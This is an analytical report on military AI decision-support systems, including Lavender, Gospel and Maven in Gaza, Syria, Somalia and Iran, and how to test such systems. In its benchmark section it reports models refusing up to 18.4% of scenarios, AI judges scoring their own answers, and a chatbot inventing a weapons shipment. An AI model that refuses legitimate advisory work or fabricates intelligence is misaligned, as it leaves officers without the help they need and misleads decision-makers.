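A 99% approval rate cannot settle this argument, because it could mean that the nominations are excellent or that reviewers barely check them. An armed force could find out by planting known errors in an exercise and randomly varying how many nominations each team receives. If teams catch the same share of errors at double the volume, human review still works at that pace. A sharp drop in the share they catch would support the critics.

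Testing the supporters' answer would require records from before and after a headquarters adopts the software. These would have to include the number of reviewers on duty, the minutes spent on each nomination, how many nominations went forward without review and how often later evidence contradicted a decision. A sample of rejected nominations needs the same follow-up, because rejecting a good target is also a mistake. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend logging so that others can audit a system's output. To test the supporters' answer, the log would also have to record which evidence the reviewer opened and for how long.

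### Loss of skill

Most writing about loss of skill is argument. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that operators who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves, but they report no measurements of this.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, make the fullest case that relying on AI can erode officers' moral judgment, in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They start from Aristotle's idea that people acquire practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation, by repeatedly exercising it. An officer who keeps accepting recommendations under time pressure forms a habit of not deliberating. They call the result moral deskilling, and they think it can happen even when the software's decisions are more accurate than the officer's would have been. They don't oppose the software,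 and they say that someone who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence. They also decline to judge whether officers who used AI for targeting in Gaza lost any skill.

The mechanism is plausible, but the opposite could also happen. If Cukor's estimate is roughly right, analysts used to get little practice at analysis, and software that fetches the data could give them more. But collecting reports by hand may teach analysts which sources tend to be late or wrong, which helps them spot a bad nomination. The effect probably depends on whether the software takes over collecting the evidence or weighing it.

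Lost skill matters most when the software fails or the network goes down. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to practice planning both with and without AI, since commanders will sometimes have no access to it. Regular exercises without AI would also provide the missing evidence on whether officers who use Maven lose skill. The Army could test officers without software before they start using Maven and again every few months, alongside a similar group that does not use it. Officers who have only ever worked with Maven would need to be studied separately, because they have no earlier skill to lose and may never have learned to do the work without it.

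## The record in war: Gaza, Syria, Somalia and Iran

Most public evidence about AI-DSS in combat comes from Israel's war in Gaza and from US operations in Syria, Somalia and Iran. The software can contribute to civilian deaths when its output is wrong, when people misread a correct detection, or when faster targeting leads to more strikes, each of which puts bystanders at risk.

### Gaza: 37,000 names and a threshold

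Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender scores people. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Gospel proposed targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Lavender at one stage marked 37,000 people for apparent links to Hamas. One Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each person and adding nothing beyond approval.

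The Lavender figures come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then approved the system for wide use.

This is a precision of 90%, in the terms used for image recognition. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no link to Hamas. The real number could be higher or lower, because the staff checked Lavender's selections against other intelligence, which can also be wrong. A person with a link to Hamas is also not necessarily a fighter.

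The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts, software combines data about individuals and a person approves the strike. The accounts conflict on whether the software scored people and how much review went into the approval.

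In December 2024 the Washington Post gave more weight to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. A hypothetical example shows why these levels matter. Suppose a strict threshold selects 20,000 people, of whom 5% are wrongly marked. A commander who wants more targets then lowers the threshold, adding 17,000 people, of whom 16% are wrongly marked. The full list now has 37,000 names and an error rate of about 10%, although nobody has changed the software. The added names are about three times as likely to be wrong as the original ones, which the average doesn't show.

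The number of civilian deaths commanders were willing to accept may have mattered more than the error rate. The officers told +972 that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. The military replied that it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually. If the officers are right, ten strikes based on Lavender would hit one wrongly marked person on average, while the limit allowed up to 150 or 200 civilian deaths. Even an error-free Lavender would have led to many deaths under that rule.

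Gaza's health ministry has counted tens of thousands of deaths in the war, but its totals don't separate civilians from fighters, and nobody has published a list of which strikes began with Lavender or Gospel. According to Airwars, Israel has never officially acknowledged killing civilians in strikes that used AI. There is fairly strong evidence that the systems helped produce targets on a large scale, but it doesn't show what share of the deaths would have been avoided without them.

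### Syria: a correct detection at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was going home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press.

Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle the military's human observers had missed and the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm, then opened a second review after an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

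Maven correctly detected a vehicle. People decided that it was a threat, during a raid on one of the most wanted men in the world, and they may have had other information that is still secret. But if Manson's account is correct, the software's part in the deaths is easier to trace here than in the other cases, since nobody would have attacked a vehicle that nobody had noticed. Higher detection accuracy would not have helped Barakat, and it might have made such an attack more likely, because a better detector finds more vehicles.

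The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, seven years later. Those who investigated the deaths before then, including NPR, could not have asked whether the detection came with a confidence score or how the operator presented it to the commander.

### Somalia: more strikes, and more deaths per strike

Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, compares Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. US special forces were stationed at the base. The table uses the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the Intercept version. The last row is calculated from those figures.

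| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had killed civilians at the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

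The higher toll per strike may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The number of strikes rose far too much for chance to explain, so the main question is why US forces struck so often.

Loosened strike policy is a strong competing explanation. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and it used private contractors more. Long before anyone outside the military knew that Maven was in Somalia, The Intercept (2019) reported that attacks had at least tripled under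 Trump and connected the loosened rules with mistakes.

The early software is also unlikely to be the main cause, because analysts in Somalia soon stopped using it. Later versions improved, and staff may have returned to them, but nobody has published when or how often. Manson's book reports that the first generation of models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures are not specific to Somalia, and the models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

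Common Dreams reports 63 US strikes in Somalia in 2019, a record at the time, and only 51 during Joe Biden's four years in office. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Trump lifted restrictions again after returning to office, and that the number reached 124 in 2025. Strikes in Somalia therefore fell while Maven was spreading through the US military under Biden, and rose when the policy changed. This suggests that having the software is not enough to cause a rise. How much Africa Command used Maven in each of these years is not public, so the figures don't rule out that the software adds to the number of strikes once the rules allow more.

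The timing may not be a coincidence either. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other US conflicts, and she writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. If the project chose Somalia partly for its looser rules, places with Maven would show more civilian harm than places without it even if the software had no effect.

Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, not that it caused the increase. The Somalia figures support his conclusion, but the policy change could easily have hidden a modest benefit. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply includes no figures.

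### Iran: the scale of the war

The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. That averages about 400 a day after the first day. An Airwars analysis found that the first days of bombing hit far more sites than any recent US or Israeli campaign.

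By July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces and the few tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. His criticism concerns the choice of strategy, which could be wrong even if Maven did everything its users asked.

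On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The published death counts differ:

- O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children.
- Airwars (2026) records at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.
- Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, gave at least 165 dead in March.
- Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.
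- Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all, as CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports.

The disagreement is also about who died. The state media figure has 48 more children than O'Connor's but 22 fewer adults.

### Four failures behind the Minab strike

Bloomberg published the most detailed investigation on 18 September 2026, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. That investigation, which Torpey summarises, and other reporting describe failures in the data, the warnings, the staffing and the use of AI.

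The *outdated intelligence* was the oldest of these. US databases listed the whole compound as a site of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which still had a base next door. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 the school had been walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, and all of this information could be found without secret sources or advanced software.

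There were also *missed warnings* at two points. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw the note. Later, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly displayed warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was years old and needed checking again. Three sources told CNN that senior officers bypassed these warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

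Staff cuts removed a further check. The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. It is hard to know whether a full team would have caught the mistake. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, but they could have used the database warnings to decide which to examine first.

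They might also have had more than a day to look at a recent image. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) describes the school as part of preselected lists of verified targets. If those lists existed well before the war, the pace of the first day can't fully explain why nobody looked. Bloomberg's sources did say that the pace left less time for additional confirmation.

Staff fed the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the list that used to take hours took minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. These users apparently relied on a check that nobody had built, and took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. This *reliance on AI* differs from the kind studied in most experiments on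 automation bias, which test whether people accept a wrong answer.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven.

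This denial and the officials' account can both be true. The software may have worked as designed, ranking the entries it received, while people trusted the result too much. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. So such a check was possible, at least by mid-2026. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

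US forces could have struck the school without Maven, since a planner using the same database by hand would have found the same wrong entry. Maven most likely contributed by making a list of more than 1,000 first-day targets manageable. A staff that could handle only 200 might have left this site out or looked at it for longer. The outdated entry is therefore the best-supported cause, followed by the bypassed warnings. The evidence for AI's role consists of anonymous officials' descriptions of what users believed, which are harder to check.

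### What the Pentagon has released

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike. Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Within a week, the first two stages of its damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible. Central Command received the formal investigation's findings in April, and Cooper said in May the work was nearly over.

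CNN's sources said that leaders had not ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They also said Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to interviews with those involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports another explanation from one of CNN's sources, that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage analysis of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted Trump's claims of success.

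More than 120 House Democrats asked in March what part AI had played in selecting the site, and more than two dozen senators demanded the investigation's findings in July. The Pentagon told CNN and Reuters that the investigation was continuing. Trump has said he doesn't think the missile was American. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had launched an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime.

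### What comparison would show the effect on civilians

AI-DSS could plausibly reduce targeting errors or speed them up. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts expect more AI to reduce errors like the one at Minab, for example by comparing military databases with Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Lewis warns that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody questions, and that software that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

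The Somalia comparison can't decide between them because it looks at only one place. A better design would use the fact that an armed force rarely gives new software to every unit at once:

effect of the software = (change in harm where it arrived) − (change in harm where it had not yet arrived)

Suppose two commands each harm civilians in 20 of every 100 strikes. The government loosens the rules for both but gives only one the software. The rate rises to 26 in the command with the software and to 30 in the other. Comparing the two suggests that the software prevented four harmful strikes in every 100, whereas a study of the command with the software would show only that harm increased after the software arrived. The comparison is valid only if both commands would otherwise have changed in the same way, so they need similar targets, terrain and rules.

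Researchers would also have to count total harm, not only harm per strike. If the command with the software launches 240 strikes and the other only 150, civilians are harmed in about 62 of the first command's strikes and 45 of the second's. The software would then have reduced the average harm per strike but increased the campaign's total harm. Much of the public argument mixes up these two results, with supporters talking about precision and critics about volume. Whether the additional strikes were worth it depends on what they achieved, which is a separate and even harder question.

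A study would need about 680 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in Somalia, between one in seven and one in five. Somalia had 64 and 153. A month of the war in Iran would provide enough strikes, but by then every combatant command had Maven, so there was no obvious comparison group. Researchers could still compare strikes that began with the software to strikes that began with a person, as long as they matched them for target type, weapon and surroundings. Without that matching, the result might only reflect which targets staff give to the software.

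The US military may not know which of its strikes used AI, as the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, suggests. He died in Iraq in February 2024 when a US strike hit a parked car metres from where he was standing. The car was one of more than 85 targets that night, and Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that computer vision had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described.

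Such a record seems feasible, because the US agency that analyses satellite imagery already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, and a strike file could carry the same notice. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

Official and independent counts of civilian deaths can differ widely. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US action there has killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, while the US has confirmed five deaths. A study that used only official figures would have almost no harm to measure. Official counts can rise as evidence accumulates, as the Pentagon's did for Yemen in a report to Congress described in Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But the data for Somalia are getting worse. DeCamp's *US Has Launched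 at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, as strikes reached a new record.

Casualty counts also leave out errors that people catch in time. The AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about a language model that confused an Arabic word for "payment" with "payload" and added people to a target list before someone noticed. Torpey mentions a chatbot that invented a shipment of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged vessel, which US forces nearly boarded. Unless an armed force records both the software's mistakes and the times people catch them, it can't tell whether a low death count reflects good software, careful staff or luck.

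The Pentagon could test Palantir's new checks without new strikes by running them on the target list for 28 February, using only the data available the day before, to see whether they flag the school. It would also have to count the valid targets they flag by mistake, because users would soon bypass these checks too if they flagged 900 of 1,000 entries.

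## Criteria and tests used to judge these systems

Running Palantir's new checks on the February target list would test one feature on one day's data. To judge a whole AI-DSS, an armed force has to decide what the system is for, test it at several levels and run enough trials to trust the results.

### A checklist with three parts

Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, give commanders a short checklist, usually called the CSET framework:

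- *Scope:* Is it clear what the system is for, and which uses are inappropriate?
- *Data:* Do the training data support the system's conclusions? Where do they come from, how often does someone update them and what irregularities might they contain?
- *Human-machine team:* How does the operator understand the output? What can the operator and the software do as a single system in a given setting?

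The table applies the checklist to a program that finds vehicles in drone video, the ammunition resupply tool that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose, and Raven Sentry, which forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan.

| | Vehicle recogniser (awareness) | Resupply tool (planning) | Raven Sentry (forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the scope defined? | Yes, if the approval names the vehicle types, sensor, terrain and weather | Yes for assigning trucks to stated needs, no for deciding which battery matters most | Yes: attacks on district and provincial centres in one country |
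| Do the data support the conclusions? | Only where the training images resemble the patrol area | The arithmetic is sound, but stock reports are often incomplete or wrong | Weakly, because attacks are rare and the enemy can change its habits |
| How does the team perform? | Test whether analysts find more vehicles with the software than without it | Test whether the supply officer notices a false stock report before the trucks leave | Test whether commanders keep watching districts that have no warning |

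Based on these answers, a commander could approve the recogniser for terrain where testers have tried it, and the resupply tool for drafting delivery plans that a person then checks. Analysts could treat a Raven Sentry warning as a reason to look more closely at a district, but the evidence was too limited to justify moving troops on that warning alone.

The data question also leaves a gap in the planning column because it mainly concerns training data. A program that allocates trucks may have no training data, but an outdated record can still cause errors, as the Minab database entry did for the strike planners. The checklist needs a question about how old the records in use are and whether the screen shows their age.

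The scope question is hard to apply to large platforms because they have many functions. Croxton reports that the Pentagon now also uses Maven for force readiness, supply chains and budgeting data. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another, and the same must hold for favourable test results. Success in finding artillery targets does not show that Maven can forecast a budget, so testers have to approve each function separately. Scope also includes the user. In an example from Probasco and colleagues, a language model that summarises reports would suit a trained intelligence officer but not a senior commander who lacks the background to spot what it left out.

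The checklist has no pass marks, so two commanders could look at the same recogniser and disagree about whether the data support its conclusions. They could settle that disagreement only with measurements.

### Five levels of evaluation

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) divides testing into four parts: the AI model, its integration into a larger system, its use by people, and its performance in operations. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines operational testing as testing a system on representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries. Even a realistic exercise differs from a war, so the table adds results in the field as a fifth part.

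| Level | Measures | Who can collect them | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Precision, recall, calibration, Brier score, share of valid plans | The developer, or a government laboratory with its own test data | Late video, wrong coordinates, human use |
| Whole system | Delay from sensor to screen, correct transfer of data, reliability, security | Government testers with access to the connected systems | Whether anyone understands or checks the output |
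| Human-machine team | Errors caught and missed, decision time and workload, with and without the software | Researchers working with serving operators | Weeks of fatigue, staff shortages and pressure from above |
| Unit | Correct decisions at wartime volume, backlog, performance when the network fails | Exercise controllers from outside the unit | Real deception, and old entries in real target lists |
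| Result in the field | Strikes that later evidence supports or contradicts, civilian harm, own losses, deliveries on time | The armed force, and partly outside investigators | What would have happened without the software |

A system can pass a test at one level and fail at the next. Suppose an army wants a recogniser that finds 60% of tanks, roughly what Maven managed in 2024, and a model does so on test images. When engineers connect it to the platform, the video arrives ten minutes late, so the marks for moving tanks are kilometres out. They fix the delay and give the system to analysts who could find 84% of tanks unaided, as soldiers did in the 2024 comparison. If these analysts look only inside the boxes the software draws, they find at most 60%, fewer than they would find without it.

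A model's score on its original test images can stay the same while the unit using it fails. Suppose an army trains its analysts to search the whole image instead of checking only the boxes the model draws. They do well with 50 images a shift, but in an exercise they get 500 and go back to checking only the boxes, so the unit fails. Extra staff solve that problem, but once the war starts, the enemy puts out dummy tanks and the unit wastes missiles on them.

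Testing the software alone cannot detect a change in how an organisation uses it. One example is Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that staff used both systems with extensive oversight before October 2023, and that policy then shifted towards accepting the output without checking each case.

The team level is the hardest to measure. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers not to rely only on operators' own reports of how well they understood a situation, and to include realistic spikes in workload. The guidebook says no off-the-shelf measures exist for the effect of a system's explanations. It notes that people often become less engaged with their work as software takes over tasks, so a team that passes at the start needs to be tested again later.

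Developers can easily run the model tests, but they have an interest in the result. In the US, the main independent check on later stages is the Pentagon's operational testing office. According to Legis1, which summarises a Government Accountability Office report, staff cuts and reorganisation have weakened that office and affected its oversight of 173 weapon programmes. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that two members of Congress have asked Defense Secretary Hegseth to justify the cuts and his decision to classify the office's weapons reports, which used to be unclassified. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to learn how systems perform in tests beyond the model level.

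### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system runs *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 3,000. The estimate comes from dividing 3 by the failure rate, where 3 approximates the negative natural logarithm of 0.05. Testers who want to allow for one failure need to plan about 4,740 trials from the start.

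A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still have about a one-in-four chance of failing this test by having at least one failure in 2,995 trials.

For a system with some failures, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval around the observed success rate *s*, with *z* = 1.96:

[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Trials | Upper bound on the failure rate after no failures | 95% interval for a success rate of 97% |
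|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 83.3% to 99.4% (29 of 30 correct) |
| 100 | 3.0% | 91.5% to 99.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 95.1% to 98.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95.7% to 97.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 96.6% to 97.3% |

With 100 trials, a 97% score is compatible with a true failure rate from 1% to 8.5%. An officer planning for failures would prepare very differently for a 1% rate than for an 8.5% rate. The same caution applies to the 97% score in DASH-3.

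The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers collect 3,000 images by taking 100 from each of 30 drone flights. Images from one flight share the same light, weather and terrain, so their errors tend to occur together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of images per flight and *r* is the correlation between errors on the same flight. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 images count as about 275 independent ones. If none of them produced an error, the upper bound on the error rate would be roughly 1.1%, more than ten times the 0.1% obtained by treating all 3,000 as independent.

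Running 3,000 trials of a planning tool is impractical. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each worked on about 20 problems, and at that rate 3,000 trials would take 150 exercises. Simulation could supply more trials, but according to the guidebook, simulations were not yet ready in February 2025 for testing AI systems under realistic mission conditions. An armed force is therefore unlikely to show by exercises alone that a planning tool almost never fails. It can show that the tool fails less often than its staff do, which takes far fewer trials if the difference is large.

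Testers can find faults faster by choosing hard cases, as the guidebook suggests, but the failure rate they measure will be higher than the rate in normal use. Suppose a recogniser fails on 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones, and one patrol image in ten is foggy. Its failure rate on patrol is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. A test with equal numbers of clear and foggy images would give a rate of 10.5%. If testers record the weather for each image, they can calculate the rate for any mix of clear and foggy images, such as a winter in which half are foggy.

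### Why good scores can mislead

More trials do not help if the scenarios are unlike the war the system will be used in. According to the guidebook, a system trained on unrepresentative data will probably be ineffective, but may look effective if the test data are also unrealistic. *WARBENCH* scored nine language models on situations from real wars, and their results varied with terrain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 for decision quality in open or desert terrain and 0.80 in cities. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than Claude in both, but it scored 0.85 in open terrain, so a buyer who compared that result with Claude's score in cities would pick the weaker model. The test included only 18 open and 28 urban scenarios, so the size of the gap between terrains is uncertain, but all nine models did worse in cities.

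A model may also score well because the test material was in its training data. *WARBENCH* uses wars since 1945, which the training data probably covers, so it removed names and places and ran two checks. The first gave models the opening of a scenario to see whether they continued it from the historical record. The second looked for signs of memorised text in the probabilities a model assigns to words, which was possible only for open models. The three closed models were therefore screened less thoroughly, and they also had the highest scores. They may be better at the task, but the benchmark can't rule out that they had memorised more.

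Developers can unintentionally fit a tool to a test. Building tools with operators present, as the DASH companies did, is a good way to improve software, but a fair final score would require problems the developers had not seen.

The software also often changes after the test. Developers retrain image recognisers, and the Pentagon has replaced the language model in Maven. Even a change that seems purely technical can have a large effect. Quantisation, for example, shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it can run on a smaller computer. At 16-bit precision, Llama-3.2-3B followed the laws of war in 31% of the *WARBENCH* cases that tested them, but at 4-bit precision it did so in only 7.5%. An army's test results for the full version of a model may therefore not hold for a version shrunk to fit a laptop.

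Testers need about 1,500 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has lowered a system's success rate from 97% to 95%. Weekly software updates would leave little time for this, so an armed force has to limit the updates, accept smaller tests that catch only large drops, or automate much of the testing.

Weak human baselines make software look better than it is, as may have happened in DASH-3. Having the developer's own engineers or a hand-picked crew operate the software is just as misleading, because the result shows only what the best users can do. The guidebook advises against using such "golden" crews to test training. A fair comparison assigns ordinary operators at random to the new software or their usual tools, and gives both groups the same problems and preparation time.

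Plans are also hard to judge because experts may disagree on the right answer, as the mission-analysis tests showed. Testers can still score some features objectively, such as whether there is enough fuel or whether the route crosses a minefield. For the rest, they can ask several experts to compare plans without knowing who or what wrote them, and report how often the experts disagreed. If experts prefer the software's plan in 55% of cases but agree with each other only 60% of the time, their preference is weak evidence that the software's plans are better.

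### Public benchmarks for military and crisis decisions

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare models. Almost all public benchmarks for military and crisis decisions test language models, and they measure quite different things.

| Benchmark | Task for the model | What the score measures | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR 2025 | Answer 519 multiple-choice questions | Knowledge of US military rules | No judgement of uncertain facts |
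| WARBENCH | Recommend actions in 136 historical situations | Decision quality and compliance with the laws of war | AI models do the scoring |
| CFPD-Benchmark | Choose a policy in 400 foreign-policy scenarios | Preferences on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances | No right answers |
| NDM Bench | Choose a policy in 151 nuclear scenarios | Preferences and consistency | No expert answers for comparison |
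| MA-Bench | Write mission analyses of ten invented crises | Share of experts' requirements met | No human analyses for comparison |
| Payne's simulation | Lead a nuclear power through a crisis | How far models escalate | Only 21 games |

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) bases its questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. It reports average scores from 81% to 95% for the 21 models tested. With 519 questions, the margin of error around 95% is about two points either way, so the order of the best models means little.

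One sample question concerns an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. The options are that the law forbids it, that the law permits it if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take precautions, or that the law permits it without restriction. The second option is correct, so the question tests whether a model can identify the rule, but not whether it can judge if 15 deaths are excessive for a particular target, as an officer would have to. In all three sample questions that Johns and colleagues print, the correct answer is also the longest. Three questions are too few to establish a pattern, but a useful check would be to score a program that always chooses the longest option.

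*WARBENCH* comes closer to real decisions because the models have to recommend an action. Three military law experts turned legal principles into checklists, which three AI models then used to score the answers. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were the judges and were also among the nine models tested, so each helped to score its own answers. The checklists limit favouritism but don't rule it out.

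Refusals also affect the ranking. GPT-5.4 Pro followed the law in 88.5% of the cases it answered but refused 18.4% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.0% and refused 10.3%. If refusals count as failures, as they would for an officer who needs advice, GPT falls to about 72%, behind Gemini at 76% and DeepSeek at 79%. Someone worried mainly about unlawful advice might prefer the refusals.

Other benchmarks measure a model's preferences instead of its correctness. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) put different countries into 400 scenarios, producing 66,473 questions for seven models. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In NDM Bench, by contrast, models chose nuclear threats and nuclear use least often when advising the United States. The questions and the models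 differed, so both results can be correct, but neither supports a general claim about which countries language models treat as more aggressive.

Results on one topic do not carry over well to another. In NDM Bench, Jensen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of models and found significant differences for 27 pairs on escalation, but for none on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons. They recommend testing each topic separately, repeating every question, shuffling the answer options and reporting refusals.

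Consistency statistics also need careful interpretation. On the questions about acquiring nuclear weapons, DeepSeek gave the same answer in all five runs for nearly every prompt, yet it scored zero on Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement. Alpha measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, and when nearly every answer is the same, chance alone produces almost complete agreement.

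Benchmark developers also have to decide how much to publish. NDM Bench published its scenarios and the models' responses, so others can check the work, but future models may train on them. CFPD withheld its full set for that reason, so outsiders can check less of its work. An armed force could publish its method and some examples, and keep a secret test set that it replaces after each round of testing.

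All six benchmarks test models without a staff, live data or a surrounding platform. They can help a buyer reject a model, such as one that recommends strikes on hospitals, but a high score does not show that a headquarters would make better decisions with that model.

### Qualified operators, certified units and incident records

CSET's five recommendations concern people and organisations, the levels that benchmarks leave out. They say commanders should set conditions for using a system, qualify its operators, certify units repeatedly, appoint an officer responsible for AI risks and record incidents. Probasco and colleagues assume that human governance will still be needed as the technology improves, and they report no trial of whether the measures reduce errors.

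The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire by itself, is a precedent for setting conditions for use. Crews may switch on its automatic mode only under strict conditions and by a set procedure. A commander could similarly allow a recogniser to be used in desert but not in snow, and withdraw permission when the weather changes.

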